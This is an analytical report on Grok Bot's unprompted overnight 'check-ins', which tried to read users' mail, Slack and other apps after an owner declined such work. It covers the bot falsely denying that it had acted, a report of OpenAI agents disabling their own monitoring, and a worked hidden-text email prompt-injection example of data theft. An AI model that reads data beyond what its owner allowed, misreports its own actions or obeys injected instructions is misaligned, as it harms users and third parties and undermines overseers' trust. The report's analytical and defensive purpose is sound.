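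Loading can go wrong more easily. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agents commonly shorten a long conversation by dropping or summarising older parts. A few long documents can push a short refusal out of the context, and a summary might include the results of the work but omit the offers the owner declined. xAI might also include less of the conversation in check-ins than in ordinary turns to save money.

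If the owner's refusal did reach the model, it would have conflicted with a check-in prompt that told the model to look through the apps for useful work. The model would have had to decide which to follow, and developers usually train models to give the platform's instructions a good deal of weight. But the model may not have noticed a conflict. It had promised only to stop making offers, so if it searched silently and made no fifth offer, it kept its promise, though that would hardly reassure the owner.

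Auto Review presumably let the requests through, even though it takes the user's messages into account. Either the refusals weren't in its input, or it didn't treat them as a reason to block a read.

The bot tried every app it had *ever* been connected to, which could help show whether the check-in had loaded any of its history. If the owner had disconnected one of those apps before the check-in, it should no longer have been in the model's list of tools. The bot would then have needed to learn about it from the chat or its memory, which would make it harder to argue that the check-in had started without any history. If all the apps were still connected, the bot could have found them in the list of tools, so its attempts wouldn't show whether any history had been loaded.

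An outside researcher could also learn a lot without xAI's records by setting up several bots with invented data behind a gateway and giving them different instructions. With one group, the researcher would only decline a recurring task, as NewCore's employee did. The researcher would tell a second group not to open any app unless asked, and would tell a third group the same thing but add that the bot should save it as a lasting rule. If the explicit order nearly eliminated the requests and the simple refusal didn't, the wording would be the likely explanation for NewCore's case. If only the saved rule worked, the cause would probably be what check-ins load from the chat.

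If neither order worked, the researcher would still need to know whether the orders had reached the model. The researcher could put a harmless instruction in the same message as an order, such as adding a made-up word to every mail search. If the gateway then logged an unprompted search containing that word, the message must have reached the model, which followed the harmless instruction but not the order to stop. If the word was missing, the result would be less clear, because either the message didn't reach the model or the model followed neither instruction.

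Asking the bot what it remembers would be a much weaker test. It would answer in a new turn, from different text, and its owner had already seen that its statements about its future conduct were unreliable.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

A better example of an agent ignoring an order to stop comes from February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent, when it began deleting large numbers of messages from her inbox. According to Krebs on Security, Yue posted screenshots on X of her pleading with the agent by instant message and ordering it to stop.

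In both cases, a person had given an agent access to their mail and then tried to restrain it by writing to it in ordinary language. This feels natural because people also give the agent work that way. But a message is only more input for the model. It doesn't cut off the agent's access, and it may have no effect on the program that keeps the agent running. Yue's job is to make AI systems behave safely, so the problem can't be blamed on users who don't understand the technology.

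In other ways the cases are quite different. Yue gave a direct order about something the agent was doing at that moment, so her meaning was clear. NewCore's employee declined offers of future work, and the requests came 15 hours later. The failures may also have had different causes. If an agent's program holds new messages until a long job is finished, the model can go on deleting email without ever having received the order to stop. Grok Bot wasn't necessarily running a job when NewCore's employee refused its offers, and its difficulty was applying the refusal in a turn that hadn't started yet.

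The harm also differed. OpenClaw was removing messages, while Grok Bot was trying to read data and never received any. Yue could see that something was going wrong, but Grok Bot's check-ins don't appear in the chat, so without the gateway its owner would have had no reason to write a second time.

Yue could also stop the agent without its cooperation, because OpenClaw is self-hosted and a user can end the program or switch the machine off. A Grok Bot runs in the cloud. At the time of the refusals, the surest way for its owner to prevent further reads was to revoke the bot's authorisation in Gmail, Slack and each of the other services. The check-ins would have continued, but the bot could no longer have used those connections, even for work the owner wanted.

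## Why did the bot say it had done nothing?

When NewCore asked one of the two bots about its activity, the bot said it had made no requests. The gateway had logged requests from that bot, so the answer was false. NewCore doesn't think the bot was trying to hide anything, because the requests didn't appear in the chat history or in the records the bot could see.

Ubergizmo paraphrases the bot's answer as a statement that it took no action. That statement was false on any ordinary reading, because the bot had tried to get data from the apps, though none returned any. "No" would have been a correct answer to "Did you read my mail?" but not to "Did you try to?" An owner who wants to know what a bot does overnight would do better to ask what it tried to do.

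The denial is a self-report, an agent's statement about its own past actions. A Grok Bot can remember the night's check-ins only if the text the platform gives the model mentions them. It's still natural to ask a bot for a self-report, because SpaceXAI tells users that Grok Bots "remember conversations", and a colleague who remembered conversations would also remember what they did last night, even without notes. SpaceXAI's phrase is literally accurate, since a check-in isn't a conversation.

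### The same night with and without a record

Suppose a user asks a bot on Monday evening to shorten a letter to a customer. The bot returns the shorter version at 6:10 p.m., and the user sends it. At 4:00 a.m. the platform starts a check-in. The model searches Gmail for a reply from the customer, but the gateway holds the search, which expires after three minutes. The model then tries the calendar, with the same result, and ends the turn without writing to the user. At 9:00 a.m. the user notices two alerts from the gateway and asks the bot whether it tried to open any apps overnight.

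If the platform writes background turns into the history the model reads, the model's input at nine contains the letter, an entry for the check-in with two failed lookups and their times, and the user's question. The model can then reply that it tried Gmail and the calendar shortly after four and got nothing from either.

If the platform runs the same check-in but leaves it out of the history, the model's input goes straight from the letter to the question. That input contains some work at 6:10 p.m. and no later work, so the model replies that it did nothing overnight.

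That reply is false, even though the bot did search its history and report what it found. The model, the question and the thoroughness of the search are the same on both nights. A more capable model would have the same gap in its history. Asking again wouldn't help either, because five denials based on the same history are no better evidence than one. A reply such as "I checked my history and found no activity" would probably reassure the user more than a plain "no", but it's no better as evidence if the history leaves out check-ins.

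NewCore's account is consistent with the night that has no record. The model could have noted its two lookups in the bot's memory before the turn ended, but lookups that return nothing don't look worth saving.

NewCore's set-up may therefore have made the denial more likely. On an ordinary account, the search might have found the customer's reply, and the bot would probably have told the user or made a note, so there would have been a record to find when the user asked at nine. However, many successful searches also find nothing of interest, and these could leave as little trace as the requests the gateway held.

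### Was it a lie?

People lie when they say something they believe to be false, usually to deceive someone. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but this case doesn't require an answer. To lie, the model would at least have needed information about the requests when it denied making them, and by NewCore's account it had none. A different model may also have made the requests, because Grok Bot can switch models between turns.

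NewCore's view deserves some weight because a lying bot would have made a more dramatic story, although a bot that can't account for its own actions also helps to sell a gateway. Adding a record of the check-in to the bot's history and repeating the question would provide better evidence. If the bot still denied the requests, missing records couldn't fully explain the denial, and concealment would become a serious possibility.

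The bot may also have made a confident guess. A language model can answer a yes-or-no question without looking anything up, and "no" is a plausible answer from an assistant that mostly acts on request. On the night without a record, a guess and a careful search produce the same reply, so the owner can't tell them apart. On the night with a record, a model that guessed might still say no, even though a search would find the entry.

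xAI's record of the turn in which the bot answered could help, if it shows whether the model searched its memory or older parts of the chat. The bot's own statement that it had checked wouldn't be enough, because that's another self-report. Even xAI's record might not settle the matter. The recent conversation is already in the model's input, so the model can use it without calling any tool, and a turn with no tool calls doesn't prove that the model guessed.

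The bot said that it hadn't acted. Even if it searched its chat history carefully and found nothing, that wasn't enough to support the claim, because the history didn't include everything the bot does. It could accurately have said, "I can't find any overnight activity in this chat."

In practice, the product hid its activity from users, whatever anyone at xAI intended. A check-in leaves nothing in the chat, and a user who asks the bot about it can get a false denial. This is a matter of xAI's design, whether or not the model was being honest.

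There is much less evidence that xAI meant to hide it. A bot that checked in every half hour would add 48 entries a day to the chat, most of them presumably with nothing to report. A designer could reasonably leave those out of the main chat to avoid clutter, but that wouldn't explain why the user had no separate list to open, or why the model couldn't see them either. The designers had thought about this part of the interface, since SpaceXAI lists "how an agent shows progress" among the parts it had to rethink for Grok Bot.

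The best-supported explanation is that the product kept no usable record of check-ins for the user or the model, and that the bot answered more confidently than it should have. The evidence doesn't show whether the bot searched before answering or guessed. For the owner, the experience was much the same as being lied to, which is one reason people readily call it lying.

### What a denial is worth

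How much an owner should trust a denial depends on how often the bot would give one even if it had made requests. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bot made requests overnight. If check-ins never enter the history, the bot answers "no" whether it made requests or not, so the owner should still think the chance is 50 percent.

Suppose instead that the history includes 90 percent of the nights on which the bot made requests, and that the bot always reports what it finds there. It would then deny making requests on every night without them and on a tenth of the nights with them. After a denial, the chance that it had made requests would be (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a denial can be nearly worthless or fairly good evidence, depending on a part of the system the owner can't inspect.

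A bot that can't see its records should say so, because an owner who hears "no" will probably stop looking. Hearing "I can't tell" would give the owner a reason to check a log that doesn't depend on the bot. An ordinary user without such a log could have received the same false answer and never found out.

Ideally, the bot would have answered that the chat showed no overnight activity, but that check-ins can happen without appearing there, so it couldn't rule out having made requests. The model could give that answer reliably only if it had been told about check-ins and the gap in its history. Otherwise, little in the chat would suggest that anything was missing, because a conversation that skips from evening to morning looks normal. The platform could supply this information in a sentence or two of the instructions it sends with every turn, which would help even if xAI never added check-ins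 to the history.

Most questions about the bot's past don't call for the answer "I can't be sure," and a bot that always gave that answer would be useless. If a user asks whether the bot sent a contract, it can look in the Sent folder. A moved meeting shows up in the calendar, and an edited document usually has a version history. The bot needs to be cautious mainly about reads and failed requests, like those in NewCore's log, because they may leave no trace that it can find afterwards.

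### How completely agents report their work

Self-reports can leave out a great deal even when a full log exists. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. On average, a report left out 90.6 percent of the actions the agent had executed, meaning that no claim in the report referred to them. The median was 94.9 percent.

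Much of this omission is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the paper points out that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. An omission isn't a false statement, so the 90.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents lie. But it does mean that a user can't infer much when a report leaves out an action. The agent may well have searched the mailbox even if its report doesn't mention it.

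The study also sorted 20,641 claims by type: 62.7 percent were that the agent had done something, 32.0 percent described an outcome, and only 5.3 percent, or roughly 1,100, were that the agent had *not* done something. The Grok Bot's denial is of this last type, which is unusually hard to support. One log entry can show that an agent sent an email, but showing that it sent none requires the whole log and knowing that it's complete. The omission figure doesn't measure how many of these negative claims were false, so we can't use it to judge whether NewCore's bot was unusual.

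The study offers little evidence that a thin report warns the user that something has gone wrong. Reports were less complete in sessions where a person had to correct the agent, but only by about 1.6 percentage points. Because omission was already above 90 percent, a user reading a single report would never notice the difference.

Grok Bot's interface is built around short reports like this. The illustration in SpaceXAI's design post shows a list of bots, each with a brief update for its user. One reads "Inbox's at 3. Two need a reply today." It describes the state of the inbox, which is what a busy person wants, but not how many messages the bot opened. Another bot reports that it has collected 14 receipts and is still missing one for an Uber ride on Tuesday. It presumably had to look for the missing receipt, perhaps in several places, but the update doesn't include where it looked.

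These updates are invented for illustration, and they are fine as summaries. But people who use such a product every day will get used to learning what a bot has done from its results, and a bot can read data without producing any results.

Grok Bot isn't the only AI agent to have made a false denial. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had denied something it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

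### Would a complete history be enough?

Adding check-ins to the history would give the model the information it lacked and would probably have prevented the simplest kind of false denial. It wouldn't make everything a bot says about itself reliable, because a model's reports can differ from its behaviour even when it has the relevant facts.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined this with agents that had to choose a direction to move in. The researchers took 33 situations in which an agent had gone wrong, showed the model the same surroundings again, and asked it questions about them. They varied how much of the agent's original reasoning the model could see, but never revealed the agent's move. Each family of questions about directions had 132 situation-question pairs.

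In three of the failures, the agent tried to walk into a wall even though the model had just correctly reported that the direction was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the study concerns reports about surroundings, not past actions. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about treating what a model can say as a guide to what it did.

The paper cautions that, in its own method, the model produces its report in a separate run, which may draw on information that played no part in the original decision. The same is true when a user asks Grok Bot in the morning about something it did at four.

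If the history contained an entry for a Gmail search at 4:00 a.m., the bot could use it to answer "Did you search my mail?", but "Why did you search my mail?" would be harder. Unless the history also kept the reasoning from that turn, the model would have to infer a likely reason from the surrounding conversation. It might say that it was looking for the customer's reply to Monday's letter, and this might be right. But it could give the same explanation if the check-in prompt had simply told it to look through every app, and the user couldn't tell from the answer which was true.

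## Was this a fault or an intended feature?

xAI built background check-ins into Grok Bot on purpose, and NewCore doesn't claim otherwise. Ubergizmo reports NewCore's view that the behaviour comes from the product's design, so there is no conventional bug to patch. The disagreement is about consent: whether people who connected their work apps had agreed to let a bot read them unprompted, and whether they had a fair chance to find out and refuse.

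### From NewCore's report to the switch

NewCore wrote to Grok Bot support on 4 November 2026, two days after xAI released version 1.0. NewCore says support replied on 5 November that the requests came from automatic background check-ins, and that neither users nor administrators had a setting to turn them off. On 12 November a switch called "proactive messages" appeared in the Cursor dashboard, where administrators manage Grok Bot. NewCore published its findings in mid-November, and Ubergizmo and ynet covered them on 23 November.

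The timing suggests that xAI added the switch because of NewCore, but xAI hasn't given a reason and updates Grok Bot several times a day. Other customers may also have complained after xAI advertised version 1.0 as having bots that take on work unasked.

Eight days is quick compared with xAI's handling of the flaw that let a malicious instruction take over a bot's server. Profero reported that flaw on 24 August, and קאהאן writes that it was still open more than 75 days later, without a substantive response. A switch for a scheduled job is probably much easier to build than a repair to the isolation around a bot's workspace, so the difference in speed doesn't show that xAI took NewCore more seriously.

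Very little of what people attribute to xAI in this affair comes from anyone speaking publicly for the company. xAI support confirmed that check-ins caused the requests, but in a private exchange that NewCore later described. xAI's public documentation is general and doesn't address NewCore's criticism, and the company's representatives didn't reply to Ubergizmo. Any defence of the check-ins therefore has to draw on what xAI had written about the product for other purposes.

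### The case for xAI

That defence is fairly good. Users connected the apps themselves, through a sign-in page for each one. xAI's stated security principle is that a bot has no access by default and can use only the accounts and apps that the user or team grants it. The onboarding message tells users that the bot works while they're away and uses connected apps. The bot also usually asks before it makes changes.

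xAI also marketed Grok Bot as an agent that acts without waiting for instructions. In its launch post, SpaceXAI promised bots that work around the clock and "only come back when something needs your approval". Most managers would be pleased if a human assistant with access to their inbox looked through it before they arrived, and would soon tire of one who asked permission each morning. A check-in that couldn't read anything outside the chat would be nearly useless.

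xAI could add that reading is different from acting. SpaceXSI describes the product as keeping "sensitive inputs and consequential actions under your control", and the limits it recommends all concern changes. When a bot reads its owner's mail, the mail goes to an agent that the owner chose, on a cloud computer that no other customer shares.

This shows that xAI didn't bypass anyone's permissions. It is less convincing evidence that users agreed to check-ins, because permission to use an app doesn't necessarily cover using it at any time and for any purpose. McAteer connected X, the social network, and asked the bot to review his posts and send him a daily brief of relevant news. He clearly agreed to let the bot read his account for the brief, but it's much less clear that he agreed to let it do so at four in the morning for a different purpose.

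The rule about changes doesn't answer the complaint either, because NewCore's bots only tried to read.

### What users could have known

NewCore objects that the onboarding message scrolls away without a request for consent. The wording is also a problem, because most people would take "keeps working while you're away" to mean that the bot finishes the jobs they have given it, which it does. The message also comes too early, since many new users presumably haven't connected any apps yet. A sentence about check-ins on the screen where they connect Gmail would have been more useful.

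The documentation was vague about check-ins, and one page was misleading. In its guide to working with Grok Bot, Cursor tells users that the transcript "shows tool activity" alongside ordinary messages. A user who read this would expect a search of their mailbox to appear in the chat, and could reasonably assume that if no search appeared, none had happened. But check-ins can include searches that the chat doesn't show.

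The sentence was already in the guide in early September and was still there on 31 October. In between, Cursor revised the sentence just before it, which explains how to refer to a saved skill. So whoever edited that paragraph either didn't notice the problem or thought only of the turns that users start.

xAI's documentation for administrators changed a good deal more. At the start of September, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* named five controls: a network policy, team rules, setup scripts, an organisation-wide off switch and the power to terminate a member's computer. By late November the list was several times as long, with settings for meetings, email, shared bots and the recording of bots' actions. xAI had also spelled out which plan each control belonged to. The off switch, for example, exists only on the Enterprise plan, so an administrator on the Teams plan can't turn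 Grok Bot off.

However, the November list of what administrators can let bots do leaves out the proactive messages switch. It includes Meetings and Agent Email, which are in the "Bot Capabilities" part of the dashboard. According to Ubergizmo, the new switch is there too. An administrator who used that list to decide what to turn off would miss the switch.

The page on approvals and privacy has a similar gap. SpaceXSI last updated it on 23 November, the day the press coverage appeared. It mentions that "other background work" can lead to an approval card, but it doesn't mention check-ins or the switch. Its instructions for removing a bot's access begin with pausing or deleting routines, which doesn't stop check-ins. A later step, revoking the connectors, does cut off the bot's access to the apps.

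xAI had reason to expect that people would want to know more. In August, InfoQ (2026) noted that early discussions of Grok Bot had raised questions about permissions and about how much control users keep over agents that run continuously. xAI's own research pointed the same way. SpaceXAI describes trying out a short written description of what a bot was doing at that moment, and finding that once people could see one step they wanted to see the rest. It concluded that they mainly wanted reassurance that the bot was working and on the right track. In the final design, the bot's avatar moves while it works, and users can hover over it to see the current action. This suits someone who is sitting at the screen. It's no help to someone who wants to know in the morning what happened overnight.

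### What the switch fixes

The switch is an improvement because a company can now turn off check-ins and still use its connectors for the work its staff request. This assumes the switch works as Ubergizmo describes, since nobody appears to have published a test.

According to Ubergizmo, though, the switch is only for team administrators, and xAI notes that ordinary members never see the dashboard page where administrators manage Grok Bot. An employee who objects to check-ins therefore has to persuade an administrator, who would probably have to turn them off for the whole team, including colleagues who like them. People who pay for their own subscription have no administrator to ask, and it's unclear whether xAI has given them an equivalent setting.

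A check-in can read an app without sending a message, but "Proactive messages" sounds like a setting for notifications. An administrator who doesn't mind a bot occasionally writing to people would have no reason to change it. "Background access to connected apps" would have been a much clearer name.

There is also no sign that check-ins now appear in the chat. Ubergizmo's article, published eleven days after the switch, still describes them as leaving no record there. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can record bots' use of connectors, which may cover check-ins, but users don't see that record in their conversations. If a team leaves the switch on, its members are probably in much the same position as NewCore's employees were, though most have no gateway to alert them. Their bots could also still give false denials.

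### Who should have to act?

xAI left the switch on by default, so check-ins continue unless an administrator turns them off. It doesn't treat every capability this way:

| Setting | What it allows | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Email | Bots read and send mail from an address of their own | Off |
| Allow Shared Logins | A shared bot acts through the account of one of its managers | Off |
| Cloud Agents | Bots hand coding tasks to other agents | On |
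| Slack Workspace Access | Colleagues outside the Cursor team use its shared bots in Slack | On |
| Proactive messages | Bots run check-ins that nobody has asked for | On |

xAI seems to have been most careful where a bot might write to strangers or act under somebody else's name. Check-ins probably looked harmless by comparison, because they mostly read things for the person who owns them. That's understandable for a personal calendar, but a work mailbox also contains other people's information, and the employer may have rules about who opens it and why.

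Defaults matter because many people never change them. Another of the three Israeli studies was about Grok Build, an xAI tool for making web apps from written prompts. According to קאהאן, the security firm Claroc found 37,571 live apps and could open 35,578 of them, nearly 95 percent, without a password. One cause was a default that let in anyone with the link. Some makers must have wanted their apps public, so the figure doesn't measure how many overlooked the setting. But Claroc estimated that about a tenth of the open apps held internal business or personal information, and it's hard to believe that all of their makers chose to publish it.

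There is a reasonable argument for leaving check-ins on, because if xAI turned them off by default, most customers would never discover a feature that some of them had bought the product for. But xAI could ask users for permission the first time a check-in is about to read a connected app. Bots already ask in similar situations. The first time a bot wants to run a command on the user's own computer, SpaceXSI has it ask in the chat, with "Always allow" and "Never" among the answers. A colleague's shared bot also asks before it uses someone else's accounts, as Cursor explains. Many people would click "Always allow" without much thought, so their answer would be weak evidence that they understood. Even so, people who objected could refuse, and everyone would have seen at least once that check-ins can read their apps.

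A refusal would also have to last. On Auto Review's current approval cards, a yes can last longer than a no. If the user chooses "Always allow", Grok Bot saves a rule and usually runs similar actions without asking from then on. If the user chooses "Deny", the bot doesn't try the action again or ask about it until the user sends another message, even one about something else. Users can write a lasting rule that makes the bot ask first, but only in the settings. A question about check-ins that worked like these cards would be of little use to someone who wanted to say no only once.

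### How a feature can be a security problem

A bug makes a program do something its developers didn't intend, and a patch restores the intended behavior. Security also depends on what the data's owner has allowed. Suppose a company lets its staff open customers' emails only to deal with a customer's request. An employee or bot that browsed those emails without a request would break the rule, even if the mail program worked perfectly.

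The usual technical checks wouldn't catch an unprompted request from the bot, because it comes with a valid token. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* makes the general point that the important change for IT teams is the authority they delegate. Once a company gives an agent access to its email and customer records, it depends on the agent to use that access only when it should.

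Check-ins may also make other weaknesses easier to exploit. When a bot reads an email, the text becomes part of the model's input, including any instructions an attacker has put there. If an attack like the one Profero described can arrive by email, a bot that opens mail only on request will read the malicious message when its owner asks for something, while a bot that checks the mailbox on its own might read it overnight, with nobody watching. NewCore didn't report any such attack, but a company that wants to limit this risk has good reason to care how often its bots read mail unprompted.

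xAI itself has changed a product that worked as designed. After the leak of Shane Mac's bank balances, which Ancell linked to the computer that a user's bots share, xAI could have pointed to its documentation and left things alone. Instead, it added the rule that bots ask before sharing such data.

The problem is harder for customers to deal with because there is no bug to fix. Security teams usually check whether they run a version with a known flaw and update if they do, but the latest version still runs check-ins, so updating isn't enough. Someone has to learn that the switch exists, understand that "proactive messages" includes reading, and turn it off. xAI could avoid this by turning check-ins off for existing accounts and asking each user whether to turn them back on.

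## What could have been exposed, and who is responsible?

NewCore's gateway stopped all 31 requests from returning data. On an account without a gateway, the results would have entered the model's context, and copies could have ended up in several other places. Some of the data would have been about people who had never used Grok Bot, such as customers and job applicants who write to its users.

### What one lookup can return

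The six apps in NewCore's log hold much of the information an office worker handles. A mail search can return contracts, salary negotiations or a sick note. Even a calendar entry can be sensitive if it lists the attendees of a meeting called "Redundancies, second round". Slack holds private messages, and Google Drive and Notion hold drafts and plans. GitHub holds the company's code and sometimes, through carelessness, the keys that give software access to its other systems.

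A single read request can also return far more than the bot needs. A request for Thursday's calendar may return five lines, but a search for "renewal" could return 20 emails, each quoting the whole earlier exchange. The bot may need only one sentence from those emails, but all of their text enters the context because the model has to process each email to determine whether it is relevant.

xAI does take care with passwords. SpaceXSI says bots sign in to websites without seeing the user's password, because Grok Bot fills in a saved login without showing it to the model. But this only protects passwords that the user has saved as passwords. If a colleague once emailed the password for the customer database, it is ordinary text in the mailbox, and a mail search could bring it into the context.

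### Where the copies can go

When a bot searches Gmail, the results pass through Cursor's server and become part of the model's input. That input goes to whichever company runs the model Grok Bot has picked for the task. The bot may then save a fact in its memory, write a file on the cloud computer or quote an email in the chat. If the bot finds nothing worth reporting during a check-in, it may do none of these, though Cursor's servers could still keep a record of the turn.

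Customers can't fully opt out of data storage. According to SpaceXSI, Grok Bot "requires data storage and does not support Legacy Privacy Mode", an older Cursor setting for customers who don't want Cursor to keep their code. So a company that chose Cursor for that setting can't use it with Grok Bot. Deleting a bot doesn't delete the files it left on the shared computer, and Cursor's terms determine how long copies stay on its servers.

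If xAI or Cursor trains a model on stored data, that data helps shape a product that other customers use. SpaceXSI says the training opt-out for Grok Bot follows the user's Cursor account and privacy settings, so someone who has opted out in Cursor should also be opted out for Grok Bot. It refers readers to Cursor's privacy policy for the contractual details.

The opt-out doesn't stop a bot from reading mail, or Cursor from storing what the bot reads. Opting out late may not help much, because developers have no easy way to remove one customer's emails from a model they have already trained, and models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

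### When an email contains instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in an email, document or web page, hoping an agent will take it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives the user's question, the platform's instructions and the email as one long text. Developers train models to treat the email as material to work on, but the training isn't fully reliable.

Suppose an attacker emails a salesperson a question about an invoice. Below the question, the attacker adds a request, in white text on a white background, to find the latest price list and open a web address that ends with the list's contents. The salesperson doesn't notice the hidden text, but the agent may search Google Drive, find the price list and open the address. The attacker's server would then record the prices as part of the address.

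In this example, the agent hasn't sent an email or changed a file. Opening a web page counts as reading, so a rule that the bot must ask before making changes might not stop the theft. Distinguishing read requests from write requests helps prevent damage to a company's records, but is much less useful for keeping them secret.

Auto Review offers some protection, because it doesn't treat text in an email as a request from the user. Some of its approval cards also warn that an action would share data outside the chat. However, Auto Review is a model and can make mistakes. Judging an action is probably harder during a check-in, when there may be no recent request to compare it with. If a bot routinely searches Google Drive at night, a search that an attacker caused won't stand out.

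A bot that reads email unattended also opens more messages, and probably riskier ones. A user's request often concerns a known customer or document, while a check-in that looks for anything new is more likely to open messages from strangers. To use invented figures, if one email in 10,000 contained an injection that works, a bot that opened 20 emails a day at its owner's request would open fewer than one of these a year. If it opened another 180 a day during check-ins, it would open about seven. The risk grows with the number of emails, and at night nobody is there to notice the bot behaving strangely.

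The server takeover that Profero demonstrated gives an idea of how much damage a successful injection might do.

### Four other data cases

Only one of the other known data cases at xAI and Cursor involved Grok Bot itself. In October 2026, Shane Mac's bank balances and spending leaked into his company's Slack after, as Ancell reported, his agents had shared one cloud computer. The leak didn't require an attacker. A bot that reads data unprompted could also leak data that its owner didn't know the bot had.

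In July 2026, Gergely reported that the command-line version of Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, had been uploading users' whole code repositories to the cloud. A coding agent has to send a model some of the user's code, but usually only the files that matter for the task. A whole repository can also contain unreleased products and old passwords. Users had prompted the tool to work on their code, but it uploaded too much of it. Taking too much data is also a concern with an agent that searches six apps to find out whether anything needs doing.

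In October 2026, The Information reported that Cursor's staff had investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for use in training. The investigation suggests that people inside Cursor thought a leak was possible, but it is only weak evidence that one occurred. Customers are even less able to check than Cursor's staff.

The largest exposure, in November 2026, came from the Grok Build web apps that Claroc had found open without a password. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the apps exposed internal data from X, SpaceXSI and 30 other organisations. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login, Researchers Fin* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) also lists patient records and employee credentials. *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* (Fadilpašić, 2026) blames default options.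 The apps later went offline, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

People had put the data into the apps themselves and no agent searched for anything, so this case provides little evidence about how Grok Bot behaves.

### The Irish regulator's request

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and is the lead regulator for several global technology companies. In November 2026 it asked X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, to stop training AI models on data gathered by Grok Bot. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on POLITICO's reporting. The regulator was concerned about third parties' information, some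 of which X had reportedly already used in training.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, doesn't name X or Grok Bot. It says that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents drew from private messages, and that they have now committed not to. The Commission considers such training a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR.

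These accounts agree on the main concern but differ on whether any training had taken place. This may be because X isn't one of the companies that made the commitment, or because it trained on information about third parties that didn't come from private messages, which the commitment wouldn't cover. The public record doesn't settle this. EconoTimes also describes a suspension, which X could presumably lift, while the regulator describes a commitment that the training won't happen.

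There is no sign that NewCore's findings prompted the request. Neither account mentions NewCore, and the Data Protection Commission's statement covers only the use of personal data for training. NewCore complained that bots had tried to read data unprompted. The bots received nothing, so their attempts yielded no mail or files to train on. The two matters are easy to confuse because both became public in November.

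The statement is still relevant to unprompted reading because the regulator notes that people who write to an agent's user are "likely to have no knowledge of the use of the agent". The user can opt out of training, but a customer who emails that user has no such setting and probably doesn't know one is needed. The regulator also says it will keep assessing other data protection issues with agents, so it could take up check-ins later.

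In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a separate inquiry into whether X had lawfully used EU users' public posts to train the Grok models. It began more than a year before Grok Bot existed and doesn't concern private mail.

### Who answers for an unrequested read?

Suppose an employee in Paris connects a work mailbox, and a check-in opens a customer's email at four in the morning. Nobody at the company asked for this. The employee, the employer and xAI would probably stand as follows:

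| | EU data protection law | US computer access law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Usually acts on the employer's behalf, but answers separately for using the data for private ends | Faces little risk if entitled to open the email |
| Employer | Answers to the customer and the regulator for how it handles the data | Is more likely to be the injured party than the offender |
| xAI | Answers for security and for keeping to its instructions, and for more if it chose the purpose of the read | Is liable only if the access was intentional and unauthorised |

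The GDPR gives most of the responsibility to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a customer's email, the controller is normally the employer. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*, which needs a contract and may act only on the controller's documented instructions. A processor that decides the purpose for itself counts as a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

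The main dispute would be over who decided the purpose of the check-in. xAI could argue that by buying an agent that works unprompted, the employer instructed it to check in, and that the bot read the email for the employer's benefit. The employer could reply that it can't have given an instruction about a feature it didn't know about. The employer's argument seems stronger for the period before 12 November, when the employer had no way to turn check-ins off. After that date, xAI could point out that there was a switch to turn them off, although its name was unclear.

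Responsibility for training is easier to assign. If xAI uses a customer's email to improve its own models, it is hard to describe that as work done for the employer, so xAI would very likely be a controller.

The employer can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the bot. Richard Nevinson of the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for Britain's version of the GDPR, said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). An employer is in a particularly weak position if an employee connected the mailbox without asking, because it may then have no contract with xAI that covers the data. The regulator could also ask why the company hadn't blocked unapproved apps.

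It is also unclear whether an unprompted read is a personal data breach, which a controller must generally report to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR defines such a breach as a failure of security that leads, for example, to unauthorised access. An employer could argue that security had worked because the bot had a valid token, but a regulator might answer that nobody had authorised this particular use. NewCore is an Israeli company, so EU law may not have applied to its two bots.

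US computer access law is narrower. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database even though he had broken his department's rules.

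That reasoning helps xAI. The employee could open the mailbox and had given Grok Bot permission to use it, so opening an email for a bad reason wouldn't be an offence. But the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers limit a person's authorisation, or contracts and policies can too. If policies count, an employer that forbids outside agents has a better argument that the access was unauthorised.

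Permission from the account's user may also not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company using people's Facebook accounts with their consent lost its authorisation once Facebook told it in writing to stop. An employer that wrote to xAI demanding an end to check-ins would therefore probably have a stronger case than one that relied on an internal rule. The four refusals NewCore's employee gave the bot are much weaker grounds for a case, because they concerned recurring work and the employee left the apps connected.

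Intent is also difficult to judge, because xAI built check-ins deliberately but a model chose which app to search, and Congress wrote the Act with human intruders in mind. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it looked at the decision to build the feature or at each request. The Act also covers attempts, so there could be liability even though the gateway held the requests. A private lawsuit would usually need at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which is a lot for one overnight search, although the cost of investigating can count.

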